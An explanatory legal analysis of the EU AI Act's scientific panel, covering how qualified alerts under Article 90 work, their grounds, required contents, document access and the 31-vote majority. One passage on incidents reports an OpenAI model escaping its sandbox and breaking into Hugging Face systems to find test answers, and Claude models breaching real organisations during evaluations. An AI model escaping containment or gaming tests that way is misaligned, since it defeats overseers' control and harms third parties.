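# Qualified alerts by the EU AI Act's scientific panel and the scrutiny of general-purpose AI providers

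## What is the scientific panel, and why was it created?

The scientific panel is a group of 60 independent experts who help the European Commission enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that develop general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 90 lets the panel send the Commission a "qualified alert", a reasoned notice that a model may pose a risk at Union level or may belong in the Act's most closely supervised class. A majority of the panel's members must adopt the alert. The panel has held this power since 2 August 2026. By 25 November 2026 no alert had become public.

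### The models and the duties of their makers

Much of the AI Act deals with finished AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, but Chapter V covers the general-purpose models that these systems are often built on. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. The provider is whoever develops or commissions the model and places it on the market under its own name, whether paid or free.

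Under the Act, systemic risk comes only from the strongest of these models and is specific to their "high-impact capabilities", which are capabilities that "match or exceed" those recorded for the most advanced models. The risk has a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It can also spread at scale along the value chain. Since high-impact capabilities are defined relative to the most advanced models, the threshold rises whenever a better model comes out, and applying it directly means testing models against each other.

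As a shortcut, *Article 51*, in the European Commission's edition as amended in July 2026, presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps on the kind of numbers computers use for fractions. A chip that performs 10^15 of them per second would need about 317 years to reach that total, and ten thousand such chips working together would need a little under twelve days. The threshold measures only the computation used in training, so it can miss a model that took less but turned out unexpectedly capable. The Commission can classify such a model by decision, on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, using the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters, the size of the training data and the number of registered users. The Commission must also amend the threshold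 when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make it outdated.

Providers of general-purpose AI models have four main duties under *Article 53* (European Commission edition). They must document how they trained, tested and evaluated the model and give this documentation to the authorities on request, provide information to companies that build the model into their own systems, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries systemic risk. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. The explainer *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) lists risk assessment and mitigation, the reporting of serious incidents, and cybersecurity. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under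 the AI Act* also lists a duty to notify the Commission, and gives 2 August 2025 as the start date for all these obligations.

The articles are short, and the Code of Practice of July 2025 details what adequate risk mitigation looks like in practice. Signing the code is voluntary. Providers that sign can cite it as evidence of compliance, while those that do not must show the Commission another adequate means of complying. The Commission can still conclude that a signatory has fallen short. According to the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the law that amended the AI Act in July 2026, such codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. A European harmonised standard would give that presumption for the duties it covers.

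A safety framework, which the Code calls a Safety and Security Framework, is a provider's written account of how it assesses and reduces systemic risk. The provider knows its model far better than any regulator does, so public authorities need people who have tested such models themselves to judge whether the account is sound.

### Who does what

The Commission has what the European Parliament and Council call "exclusive competence" to supervise general-purpose AI models, while national authorities check many of the AI systems built on them. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises the models. Under Article 3(47), references to the AI Office in the Act are read as references to the Commission, so an alert addressed to the AI Office is an alert to the Commission. The Commission can demand documents from a provider, test its model, require measures and impose a fine of up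 to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Board consists of representatives of the Member States. The Commission consults it on how many experts the panel should have and must inform it before acting on an alert, though Article 90 does not require the Board's consent. The Advisory Forum brings together interested parties and advises on the whole Act, including standards. According to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), the forum's members come from academia, civil society and industry, including small companies and startups, and bodies such as the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and its Agency for Fundamental Rights have a permanent role.

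The scientific panel is narrower and more technical than the Forum. It deals mainly with general-purpose models, and only the panel can issue a qualified alert. Its members serve in a personal capacity and may not work for a provider of AI systems or models, whereas a company can sit in the Forum and argue its case there. The two bodies are easy to confuse because the Commission appointed them on the same day and both give advice.

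Alerting is one task among eight. The list stands in Article 68(3), which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68* reproduces. The panel advises and supports the AI Office, in particular by:

- alerting it to possible systemic risks at Union level from general-purpose AI models, under Article 90;
- helping to develop tools and methods for evaluating what general-purpose models and systems can do, including benchmarks;
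- advising on which general-purpose models to classify as carrying systemic risk;
- advising on the classification of general-purpose models and systems more widely;
- helping to develop tools and templates;
- supporting national market surveillance authorities, the bodies that check AI systems in each country, when they ask for it;
- supporting market surveillance that crosses borders;
- supporting the AI Office in the Union safeguard procedure, in which the Commission reviews a disputed national measure against an AI system.

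The panel does most of this work on request. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which established the panel, sets out the procedure. For each task, the Commission may appoint two contributors and a rapporteur to lead the work, after consulting the panel's chair. The AI Office runs the panel's secretariat with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. These rules would let the Commission largely decide what the panel examines, except that the Regulation also allows members to decide "at any time" to prepare a qualified alert, or take up another of the panel's tasks, on their own initiative.

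The Commission may also appoint an individual expert from the panel to evaluate a model on its behalf under Article 92, a role outside the panel's listed tasks. It must then check whether the evaluation would compromise the expert's current work for the panel and, if so, give that panel work to someone else.

### Why legislators wanted outside experts

EU legislators explain a law's purposes in its recitals, the numbered paragraphs before the articles. According to *Recital 151* in the European Commission's edition, the panel's main purpose is to support the AI Office in monitoring general-purpose models, with experts chosen for "up-to-date scientific or technical expertise". A more practical purpose is to let Member States draw on the same experts for their own enforcement, so that each doesn't have to find a full set of specialists alone.

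The argument from expertise is plausible because the work is technical. In *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025), the European Commission asked for knowledge of areas such as model evaluation, risk mitigation, cybersecurity and the measurement of computation, and for a PhD or equivalent experience. According to the Commission's page on the panel, most of those it chose work at universities, and the rest work in organisations linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society. The Commission could in principle hire such people as officials, and it seems to have needed more of them even after appointing the panel. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council wrote that the Commission should give the AI Office adequate resources, including enough permanent staff with in-depth technical expertise. This request does not establish that there was a shortage,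 but it suggests that legislators did not think the office was amply staffed.

Trust, as well as expertise, helps explain why the panel's experts come from outside the European Commission and may act without being asked. The preamble to the Commission's Implementing Regulation cites this reason and says members should be independent of every provider, declare their interests publicly and act in the public interest. The AI Act also forbids them to seek or take instructions from anyone when carrying out their tasks. An official in the AI Office, by contrast, works under a hierarchy and has other duties. A panel member who thinks a model is dangerous can put that view to the 59 other members, and if a majority agrees, the Commission receives it in writing.

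*Recital 163*, in the European Commission's edition, comes closest to stating what legislators hoped alerts would do. It says that the panel should complement the governance of general-purpose models and that its alerts should "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". To give the experts the information they need, the recital also calls for a mechanism through which the panel can ask the Commission to obtain documents or information from a provider. The Commission also expected alerts to have consequences for companies, as it justified the majority requirement by the "possible implications" of an alert for the provider concerned.

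The word "trigger" is stronger than the binding text. Under the European Commission's edition of *Article 90*, the Commission "may" use its powers once it has received an alert and informed the Board. Recitals help courts and officials interpret an article, but they do not create a duty that the article leaves out. Legislators apparently wanted alerts to lead to investigations, yet they left the choice to the Commission.

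### From the Act to a working panel

Setting up the panel took most of the two years between the Act's entry into force and the start of the Commission's enforcement powers over model providers.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 7 March 2025 | The Commission adopts Implementing Regulation 2025/454, which establishes the panel and sets a maximum of 60 members |
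| 16 June to 14 September 2025 | The call for experts is open |
| 2 August 2025 | Article 68 and the duties of model providers begin to apply |
| 1 June 2026 | The Commission appoints 60 experts for renewable two-year terms |
| 27 July 2026 | The amending Regulation enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over model providers and the panel's power to issue alerts begin to apply |

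For a year, providers had duties that the Commission could not yet enforce with these powers. The experts took office only two months before that year ended, eight and a half months after applications had closed. Their first term runs to about June 2028, which gives them roughly 22 months to issue alerts.

By 2026, the standards that companies needed for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, and the national authorities that were to supervise these systems were behind schedule. The European Parliament and Council so postponed the duties for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028. They kept 2 August 2026, the last date in the table, as the general date of application, and the rules on supervising model providers began to apply then. The preamble to the amending law mentions only one change aimed at the panel itself, a simpler fee structure for Member States that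 call on its experts.

The scientific panel can formally alert the Commission to a suspected problem, giving its reasons, and its members can then advise on the measures that follow. It has no power to make decisions about any company, so it cannot compel a provider to hand over a document, order a test or impose a fine. Can it still cause a finding against a provider, or at least shape one?

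## What can a qualified alert be about?

A qualified alert has to be about a model. Article 90(1), in the European Commission's edition of the Act, lets the panel issue one when it "has reason to suspect" either (a) that a general-purpose AI model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or (b) that the model meets the Article 51 conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. Neither ground mentions the provider's conduct, its compliance with the Act or its safety framework. Experts who think a framework is poor therefore have to connect that criticism to one of the two grounds, and their chances of doing so depend mostly on what "risk" means.

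### Ground (a): a concrete risk

"Reason to suspect" is a low standard. The panel needs grounds for thinking that a risk exists, but it doesn't have to prove the risk. The amending law of July 2026 is little help in judging how strong the panel's suspicion must be, because its drafters seem not to have chosen their wording with much care. One article requires a national authority to have "well-founded and sufficient reasons to suspect" an infringement before asking the AI Office to examine certain AI systems. Another lets an authority send such a request when it simply "has reason to suspect non-compliance".

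The Act defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, according to Springlex's *Article 90 Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel*, an online edition that inserts definitions into the text. The harm need not have happened yet, and an unlikely harm can count if it would be severe enough.

The Act does not define "concrete" or "identifiable". Recital 163 uses the phrase "concrete and identifiable", which suggests that a risk must be both. In the ordinary sense of the words, a risk is identifiable if the panel can name the harm and explain how the model could cause it, and concrete if it comes from this particular model in the form people can use. A warning that advanced AI might one day help terrorists would meet neither condition. Test results showing that a named model on the EU market gives novices working instructions for a dangerous pathogen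 would probably meet both.

The Act doesn't define "at Union level" either. Systemic risk, by definition, has a significant impact on the Union market, so the phrase presumably excludes harm confined to one customer or one town. A first incident in one member state could still be evidence of a Union-level risk if the same model is on sale in the other 26.

It is less clear whether ground (a) covers only systemic risk. The heading of Article 90 and the panel's list of tasks refer to "systemic risks", but the ground itself refers only to "risk" and applies to any "general-purpose AI model". This affects whether the panel can issue an alert about a model that the Commission has not classified as posing systemic risk but that turns out to be dangerous. It probably can, because Article 52(4) lets the Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk after an alert on ground (a), and that power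 would be almost pointless if ground (a) covered only models already classified that way.

Both grounds require a general-purpose AI model, and some dangerous models may not be one. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) discusses a biology model whose release could make it easier to develop biological weapons. The paper concludes that classifying ESM3 as systemic "does not seem to be possible" under the current rules, partly because of ambiguities in the Act and partly because of the Commission's non-binding guidelines. Those guidelines cover models trained with more than 10^23 floating-point operations and "capable of generating language", according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025), a copy of a Commission announcement. ESM3 works with proteins, and if it isn't a general-purpose model, the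 panel cannot use ground (a) either, however concrete the risk.

The definition excludes models still in development, which also limits both grounds. However, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the exception for models that a provider builds into its own systems for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk.

### Ground (b): a model in the wrong class

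Ground (b) requires only good reason to think that a model's training passed the 10^25 threshold, not evidence of danger. Its obvious use is to catch a provider that has not reported its model. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the high-impact condition, or of learning that it will. *Recital 113* of the Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes alerts as a way to make the AI Office aware of models that "should possibly be classified" as having systemic risk.

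The provisions linking alerts to classification don't fit together well. Article 51(1)(b), on classification by Commission decision, mentions a qualified alert without specifying a ground. Article 52(4), which covers the same kind of decision, specifies an alert under "Article 90(1), point (a)", the concrete-risk ground, where one would expect point (b). The criteria that the Commission must apply don't suit point (a) either. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XIII*, the decision depends on whether a model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those in Article 51, and a model can have these without posing a concrete risk.

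A drafting error would explain this, though not one caused by a late swap of the two grounds. *Article 68h*, a February 2024 draft of the alert provision, already lists them in their present order. Parliament and Council could have corrected the reference in July 2026, but they did not change Articles 51, 52 or 90.

The text can also be read as making sense as it stands. Under Article 51, a model meets the first condition if it has high-impact capabilities, and the second if it has equivalent capabilities or impact "based on a decision of the Commission". Strictly, no model can meet the second condition until the Commission has decided. The panel therefore can't suspect that a model already "meets" it before that decision, and if the model also falls short of the first condition, only ground (a) is available. On this reading Article 52(4) is correct, because the panel reports a concrete risk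 and the Commission then checks the model against Annex XIII. If a model already meets the first condition but nobody has notified the Commission, the Commission can designate it under a separate power in Article 52(1).

This explanation is probably too neat, and an error seems more likely. Recital 163 describes ground (b) as covering a model that meets "the criteria that would lead to a classification", which avoids the circularity and includes models the Commission has yet to decide on. The explainer from artificialintelligenceact.eu also treats ground (b) as covering both conditions. Any error should have little practical effect, because the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative and so can act on what it learns from an alert on either ground. The panel could also cite both grounds in one alert whenever it has evidence for both.

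### What an alert must contain

Article 90(3) requires an alert to be "duly reasoned" and to include at least three items:

- the point of contact of the provider of the model concerned;
- a description of the relevant facts and the panel's reasons for the alert;
- any other information that the panel considers relevant, including, where appropriate, information it has gathered on its own initiative.

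The first item refers to the provider of a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Read literally, this would prevent the panel from issuing an alert about a model outside that class, which is the kind of model ground (b) is meant to find. Reading the phrase as loose drafting makes more sense.

Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) reproduces the Commission's rule that an alert must contain all of these items. According to Springlex's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025), the AI Office's two-week period for processing an alert starts only when the Office has received a complete alert.

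The list does not require the panel to name a rule that the provider has broken, so the panel can raise an alert about a provider that has complied with every rule. By contrast, a national authority that asks the AI Office to examine an AI system under the new Article 75(2a) must identify "the provisions of this Regulation that have allegedly been infringed". Nothing in the list stops the panel from also describing a weak safety framework among the relevant facts, and the third item lets it use material it found itself, such as a published framework or a member's own tests.

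### Can a deficient framework be the reason for an alert?

On a narrow reading, a flaw in a provider's safety framework cannot be the subject of a qualified alert. Ground (a) requires that a model pose a risk, and a flaw in a document doesn't make a model dangerous. The word "concrete" in that ground supports this reading. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) summarises Article 55 as requiring providers of systemic models to assess and mitigate "possible systemic risks at Union level". A safety framework deals with these possible risks, including many that will never materialise, so a provider could fail badly to plan for one without its model posing a concrete risk.

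Other parts of the Act also support the narrow reading, because legislators referred to infringements there when they wanted an infringement to be the trigger. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes the complaints channel under Article 89(2), through which companies that build on someone else's model can report a suspected breach of Articles 53 to 55 by that model's provider. The July 2026 provisions on AI systems also depend on suspected non-compliance. Parliament and Council could have added a similar trigger to Article 90 when they wrote those provisions, but they did not. This omission is weaker evidence than it seems, because the amending law mainly concerned AI systems and the simplification of their rules, and legislators may never have considered changing the alert grounds.

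The wide reading starts from the definition of risk, which has probability as one of its two parts. Safeguards change that probability. Suppose that 10,000 people a year try to get a model's help with a serious cyberattack, and that the model is capable of helping all of them. If a filter stops 99 in 100 attempts, 100 people get help, compared with all 10,000 if there is no filter. The model's capabilities are the same in both cases, but each attempt is a hundred times more likely to lead to harm without the filter. A missing or failed safeguard can therefore make a risk concrete, and the panel could not describe that risk properly without discussing the safeguard.

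Other parts of the Act also support this reading. Article 90(3) leaves the panel to decide which facts are relevant. Article 68 lists alerting the AI Office to "possible" systemic risks among the panel's tasks. Article 55 uses the same word for the risks providers must manage, so the contrast between "possible" and "concrete" is less sharp than the narrow reading requires. Recital 163 presents alerts as part of the panel's support for monitoring, and it would be odd to monitor a model while ignoring the measures that control it.

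The wide reading is stronger on the meaning of risk. If the Act defines risk partly by probability, the panel must be able to consider whatever raises or lowers that probability. But the panel still has to identify a harm and a model that could cause it. A defect in a company's safety framework can be evidence for an alert, even the most important evidence, but it isn't a ground on its own. No alert has been published that would show how the panel or the Commission reads the Act, so the text is the only guide so far.

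### Three cases

**A vague framework and no dangerous model.** A provider promises to take "appropriate measures" if its model becomes dangerous, but doesn't say what would count as dangerous or what the measures would be. Every test so far has shown that the model has modest abilities. Ground (a) is not met on either reading. On the wide reading, a missing safeguard raises the probability of harm, but no one has identified a harm that this safeguard would prevent.

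A literal reading of Article 90(1)(b) offers a way around this. If training passed the 10^25 threshold, the model presumptively meets an Article 51 condition, and the panel could issue an alert on ground (b) for that reason alone, because the provision doesn't require the classification to be new to the Commission. But the alert would then concern the model's classification, and Article 90(2) lets the Commission use its powers "for the purpose of assessing the matter". If the model is already on the Commission's published list of systemic models, there is nothing left to assess, and the AI Office could close the alert. Using ground (b) to complain about a framework looks like a misuse of it.

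The Commission does not need an alert to examine a vague framework, because it can request documents from the provider. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first such requests on 29 August 2026. One set covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. This power makes the dispute over Article 90 less important for defects that are only in the documents, although the Commission decides whether to use it.

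Suppose a provider has a sound framework but ignores it. The provider has promised not to release a model with strong hacking abilities until outside testers have tried to break its filters. It releases the model without the tests, and researchers get past the filters within a day. On the narrow reading, the panel can issue an alert because the released model now helps with attacks, and the broken promise is background. On the wide reading, the broken promise is part of the explanation of why the risk is concrete. Both readings lead to an alert, but the Commission would learn much more about the provider's conduct from an alert written on the wide reading.

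Now suppose the provider skipped the tests but the filters happened to hold. The provider has still departed from its framework, but the evidence of risk is much weaker. The narrow reading rules out an alert. The wide reading might allow one if the model's abilities are dangerous enough that releasing it with untested filters is itself a concrete risk. That seems arguable for a model that could help cause mass casualties, and doubtful for most others.

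This case is also the hardest to prove from outside the company. A published framework shows what the company promised, but usually only insiders know which steps it skipped. According to Help Net Security, the AI Office has opened an anonymous reporting tool for insiders, including engineers, contractors and compliance staff, but Article 90 doesn't give the panel a right to see what they send.

A qualified alert can be about a model that is more capable than its provider's framework assumes. For example, a provider designs its safeguards for a model that can explain known software vulnerabilities. After release, independent testers find that the model can discover new ones and exploit them without help. The provider has followed its framework exactly, and the framework may have been reasonable when the provider wrote it.

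The case for an alert is strong here on either reading. The narrow reading requires only the new capability and a plausible route from it to large-scale harm. The wide reading also covers the existing safeguards, which were built for a weaker model, so their success in earlier tests is poor evidence that they will work now. A company might object that a capability seen in a laboratory is not yet a concrete risk, particularly if the testers had switched off the filters. This is a serious objection, and the panel would need evidence about the model as customers receive it. If the Commission had not yet classified the model as systemic, the same test results could also support ground (b).

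So the panel has the strongest basis for an alert when a model has outgrown its framework, and the weakest when the framework is merely badly written. Yet a provider whose model has outgrown its framework may have broken no rule at the time of the alert, while a provider with a badly written framework may have been in breach from the start.

### Models marketed before 2 August 2025

Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, providers of general-purpose AI models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to take the steps needed to comply with "the obligations laid down in this Regulation". In July 2026, Parliament and Council changed the article's rules for AI systems but left this one unchanged.

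The period postpones only the providers' obligations, and Article 90 has no exception for older models. The panel has therefore been able to issue alerts about these models since 2 August 2026, a year before their providers have to comply. A model that went on sale in early 2025 can pose a concrete risk in 2026 even if its provider is not yet required to have a safety framework.

Until August 2027, though, the provider of an older model has a good defence to any claim that it has breached Article 53 or 55. On the wide reading, the provider's lack of a framework may help to show that the model is risky, but it does not show that the provider has broken the law. For these models, it therefore matters whether an alert can be based on risk or only on infringement, since a panel limited to infringements would have almost nothing to report.

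Ground (b) may even be more useful for older models than for new ones. A provider could argue that the transition period also postpones the duty to notify the Commission about a systemic model, since that duty is an obligation. If that is right, the Commission may not hear about some older models from their providers until 2027, but the panel could alert it to them earlier.

The rule is harder to apply to updated models. The law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*, interprets it as giving the extra time if a model and its modified version both reached the market before 2 August 2025, but not if both came later. Article 111(3) does not mention models released before that date and modified after it. Whether the extra time applies to the modified version then depends on whether it counts as a new model, so an alert about a long-running product should specify which version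 it concerns and when that version reached the market.

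## How do the experts get from a suspicion to an alert?

A few panel members can start work on an alert, but only a majority of the whole panel can issue it. The European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2025/454 sets out the steps in between. With 60 members, the numbers are:

| Step | Who decides | Members needed | Provision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start preparing an alert | The members who want one | No minimum | Article 7(2) |
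| Ask for a hearing | Three members ask, and the Chair may then take the request to the Secretariat | 3 | Article 7(5) |
| Ask for a provider's documents | A rapporteur asks with the authorisation of at least one third of the members, and the AI Office then decides | 20 | Articles 15 and 16 |
| Issue the alert | A simple majority of all members | 31 | Article 18(1) |

The two middle steps are optional. Members with good public evidence could draft an alert and take it straight to a vote.

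### Starting work

Suppose a panel member buys ordinary customer access to a new model and finds that it breaks into practice networks far more often than it did in the company's published tests. Two other members repeat her tests and get the same result. Under Article 7(2), the three can begin preparing an alert that day. They don't need permission from the Commission, the Chair or the other 57 members. Their work will be unpaid, because fees cover only tasks that the AI Office has requested.

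The Commission's rules let members start an alert but leave the decision to the majority, because Article 90 of the Act gives the power to issue alerts to the panel. The wording of Article 68, as reproduced on euaiact.com, could have covered alerts from single members, since it required the Commission to lay down how "the scientific panel and its members" issue them.

If the three want to hear from stakeholders first, they can ask for a thematic hearing. The Chair "may" then ask the Secretariat to organise one, but doesn't have to. Outside testers, victims of an attack and the provider itself could all give evidence, though the Regulation doesn't require anyone to attend or the meeting to be open. The public has a right to know only who took part in the hearing and its conclusions. *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024), comments on the Commission's draft by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute,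 had also asked for the agenda and minutes, within two weeks.

Even this limited publicity makes a hearing a poor way to look into one company quietly. If the panel announced a hearing on AI and cyberattacks a week after a major release, the provider would guess the reason. Hearings seem better suited to wider questions, such as whether a certain kind of safeguard works.

### Evidence the panel can get for itself

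Article 90 lets the panel base an alert on information it has gathered on its own initiative, so members don't have to see a company's internal documents first. Their own tests are a good start, because they show the model as any customer can use it. Before the Commission chose the experts, Zenner (2025) argued in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that the panel needed people who had uncovered models' capabilities and risks while working outside the leading companies. Zenner, who advises a member of the European Parliament, worried that national quotas would fill the seats with generalists. The Commission now lists capability evaluation and cyber offence among the areas that the panel's members cover, so some of them should be able to run such tests or judge other people's.

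System cards are reports that companies publish with new models, usually including their own test results. A company can hardly dispute its own figures, but it chooses which ones to publish and may withhold details of dangerous tests. In the invented case, the strongest evidence is the gap between the card's results and the members' results, which the panel can establish without asking the company for anything.

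Incidents are another source of evidence. In July 2026, as Help Net Security reported, an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, a closed-off test environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find test answers. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had breached real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations, because a misconfiguration had left supposedly isolated test environments with internet access. Reports like these are strong evidence of what a model can do. But both incidents happened during testing, so the panel would still have to show that a model on the EU market poses the same risk in the form customers get. The panel would also depend partly on what the companies chose to disclose.

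Public evidence is weakest on how often things go wrong in ordinary use. Outsiders can show that a filter fails in 30 of their own 100 attempts to bypass it, but only the provider knows how many real users have tried the same thing and how many succeeded.

Outside evidence can also be too imprecise for an alert about classification. Engineers commonly estimate training computation at six operations per parameter for each token, a fragment of text. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would have needed about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, above the Act's threshold of 10^25. If it actually had 160 billion parameters, the total would be 0.96 × 10^25, just below the threshold. An outsider's guess about size could easily be wrong by that much. Such a guess might still give the panel "reason to suspect", but confirming the total would require the company's records.

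### Asking for a company's documents

The panel cannot demand those records itself. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission "may" request information from a provider after a "duly substantiated request" from the panel, if access is necessary and proportionate for the panel's tasks. The Commission makes its own requests to assess whether a provider complies with the Act, but a request made for the panel only has to serve the panel's work, so the experts don't need to suspect a breach.

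Article 91(3) refers to the panel's tasks "under Article 68(2)", which is probably a mistake. In artificialintelligenceact.eu's edition, Article 68(2) sets the conditions for membership and refers to "the tasks set out in paragraph 3". The Implementing Regulation cites paragraph 3, which is the sensible reading, and a provider would gain little by arguing otherwise.

Only a rapporteur can make the request, and at least 20 members must authorise it. The rapporteur must name the people working on the task, state the purpose, and show that a refusal would prevent the rapporteur from carrying out the task and that the request doesn't go beyond what the task needs in amount, scope, detail and type. A request for the results of the company's break-in tests on the released version, with the filters on and off, is much more likely to succeed than a request for everything the company has on cybersecurity,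 which would fail because it is too broad.

The first test can be hard to meet for an alert, which needs only a reason to suspect a risk. Public evidence can supply that reason, so the AI Office could answer that refusing the documents doesn't prevent the panel from issuing its alert. By that reasoning, stronger public evidence would weaken the experts' case for seeing anything more. They can reduce the problem by describing their task as "establish whether the failures seen in outside tests also occur among customers" rather than "prepare an alert", because only the provider's records can show whether those failures occur among customers.

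The AI Office then has two weeks from receiving a complete request to process it. If it asks the rapporteur for more information, the request doesn't count as complete until the answer arrives, so a question on the thirteenth day could add another two weeks to the panel's wait. If the AI Office refuses the request, it must give the panel its reasons, but the Regulation gives the panel no right of appeal. The AI Office must also report regularly to the AI Board on the requests it receives and the decisions it takes, so Member States would notice a pattern of refusals. Even when the AI Office finds a request necessary and proportionate, it "may" prepare the decision that the Commission needs to issue, but isn't required to.

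The AI Office's two weeks are also only part of the wait for documents. The Commission sets the provider's deadline case by case, and the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before any request goes out. If the rapporteur needs a week to collect 20 authorisations, the AI Office uses its two weeks and the provider gets four, the documents arrive after seven weeks. If the provider updates the model every month, the tests in those documents may by then have been run on an older version.

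Before reading anything, the rapporteur must declare that the team will use the information only for the stated purpose and describe how it will keep the information confidential. The AI Office can refuse access if that description gives it reason to expect a risk to data security or confidentiality. Only the rapporteur and contributors get access, and only for a limited time, though they can ask for an extension. The Future of Life Institute had wanted the access period to cover the whole task plus 30 days.

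The restriction on purpose could unexpectedly keep a rapporteur from using evidence in an alert. Suppose the AI Office asks the panel to design a benchmark, and the rapporteur obtains test results for that work. If the results are alarming, using them in an alert would appear to break the declaration, unless the stated purpose was wide enough to cover that use.

These access rules apply only to documents that the Commission has requested at the panel's request. Mondaq reported that the AI Office made its own requests in August 2026. The answers could contain what the panel needs, but the Regulation has no procedure for panel members to ask for files that the Commission already holds. The AI Office could still share them with a rapporteur, and would presumably prefer that to asking a company for the same documents twice.

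Panel members whom the Commission appoints to evaluate a model may see its source code, because *Article 92* of the AI Act lets the Commission request access to it. This access is unlikely to help with drafting an alert, because the Act provides for evaluations of systemic risk "in particular following a qualified alert", and what the evaluators learn stays confidential.

### Can the members' own alert have a rapporteur?

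The three colleagues in the example started work on their own initiative and have no rapporteur. Without one, they cannot ask for documents, however many members support them. If only the Commission's assignments can have rapporteurs, the colleagues' right to act unprompted is much less useful.

The Regulation is inconsistent about who appoints the rapporteur. Article 7(2) leaves it to the Commission, in consultation with the Chair. Article 15(2) refers to a rapporteur appointed by the Secretariat, and recital 6 mentions the Chair and the Secretariat together. Commission staff run the Secretariat, so the panel needs their agreement under any of these versions.

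Article 7(2) also leaves unclear whether rapporteurs are appointed for unprompted alerts. Its first sentence covers appointments for "each task" under Article 68(3), and its second lets members prepare alerts on their own initiative. These could be read as separate procedures, with rapporteurs only for the Article 68(3) tasks. The rule on hearings gives this reading some support, because it refers to tasks under Article 68(3) "and 90", which suggests that alerts are a separate category.

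The case for allowing a rapporteur is stronger. Alerting the AI Office is one of the tasks listed in Article 68(3), as artificialintelligenceact.eu also notes. The second sentence of Article 7(2) mentions qualified alerts "or other tasks", which makes an alert a task too. The rule on fees also supports this reading. Rapporteurs are paid "where such tasks have been requested by the AI Office", a condition that would be pointless if they worked only on requested tasks.

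The Future of Life Institute proposed naming qualified alerts among the documents for which the Secretariat may appoint a rapporteur, which would have removed the doubt. The final text doesn't name them there, but little can be inferred from the omission, because the phrase "each task" already covers alerts if they count as tasks.

An own-initiative alert can probably have a rapporteur, but the Commission "may" appoint one and doesn't have to. The Regulation sets no deadline for the appointment and doesn't require reasons for refusing it, although it does require reasons for refusing a request for documents. An AI Office that didn't want the panel to see a company's files could therefore leave the post empty and avoid ruling on a request for them. Nothing suggests that it has done this. Still, members who expect to need documents should ask for a rapporteur in writing at the start.

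### Thirty-one votes

An alert needs the support of "at least a simple majority of the members of the scientific panel", and members who don't vote still count towards the total. On a panel of 60, that means 31 votes, which is 69% of the voters if 45 people vote, 78% if 40 vote, and all of them if only 31 vote. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against, and a 30–30 split produces no alert.

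The Regulation makes no exception for members who step aside because of a conflict of interest. If ten did so, the other 50 would apparently still need 31 votes, or 62%. Vacant seats, however, do not count as members. With 58 members, 30 votes would be enough, while a request for documents would still take 20.

The panel has at most three members from any one country, so the 31 must come from at least 11 countries. A government that won over all its own nationals would control at most three votes. Differences in expertise may be a bigger obstacle. The panel includes people who work on fundamental rights, medicine or computing hardware as well as on cyberattacks, so the three colleagues will need many votes from members who couldn't repeat their tests.

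The draft Regulation required a higher, "qualified" majority, which would have meant 40 votes if set at two thirds, a common level for such majorities. The Future of Life Institute objected that this was disproportionate because an alert doesn't automatically lead the Commission to classify a model, and it warned of deadlock. It asked for a simple majority, which the final text has. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers see EU Commission finalize panel of scientific experts*, reported significant changes from the earlier draft, including on internal procedures, but this doesn't establish that the nonprofit's comments caused the change to the voting rule.

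How the panel votes is unclear. Its rules of procedure must cover voting, "including through silence procedure", and the Regulation requires their publication. But the European Commission's page on the panel, as updated on 5 November 2026, has the members' biographies and their declarations of interest, confidentiality and commitment, but no rules of procedure. Either the panel hasn't adopted any, or the Commission hasn't published them where readers would expect to find them. It is therefore not known who can put a draft alert to the vote, how long members have to read it, whether they vote in secret, or whether silence ever counts as consent.

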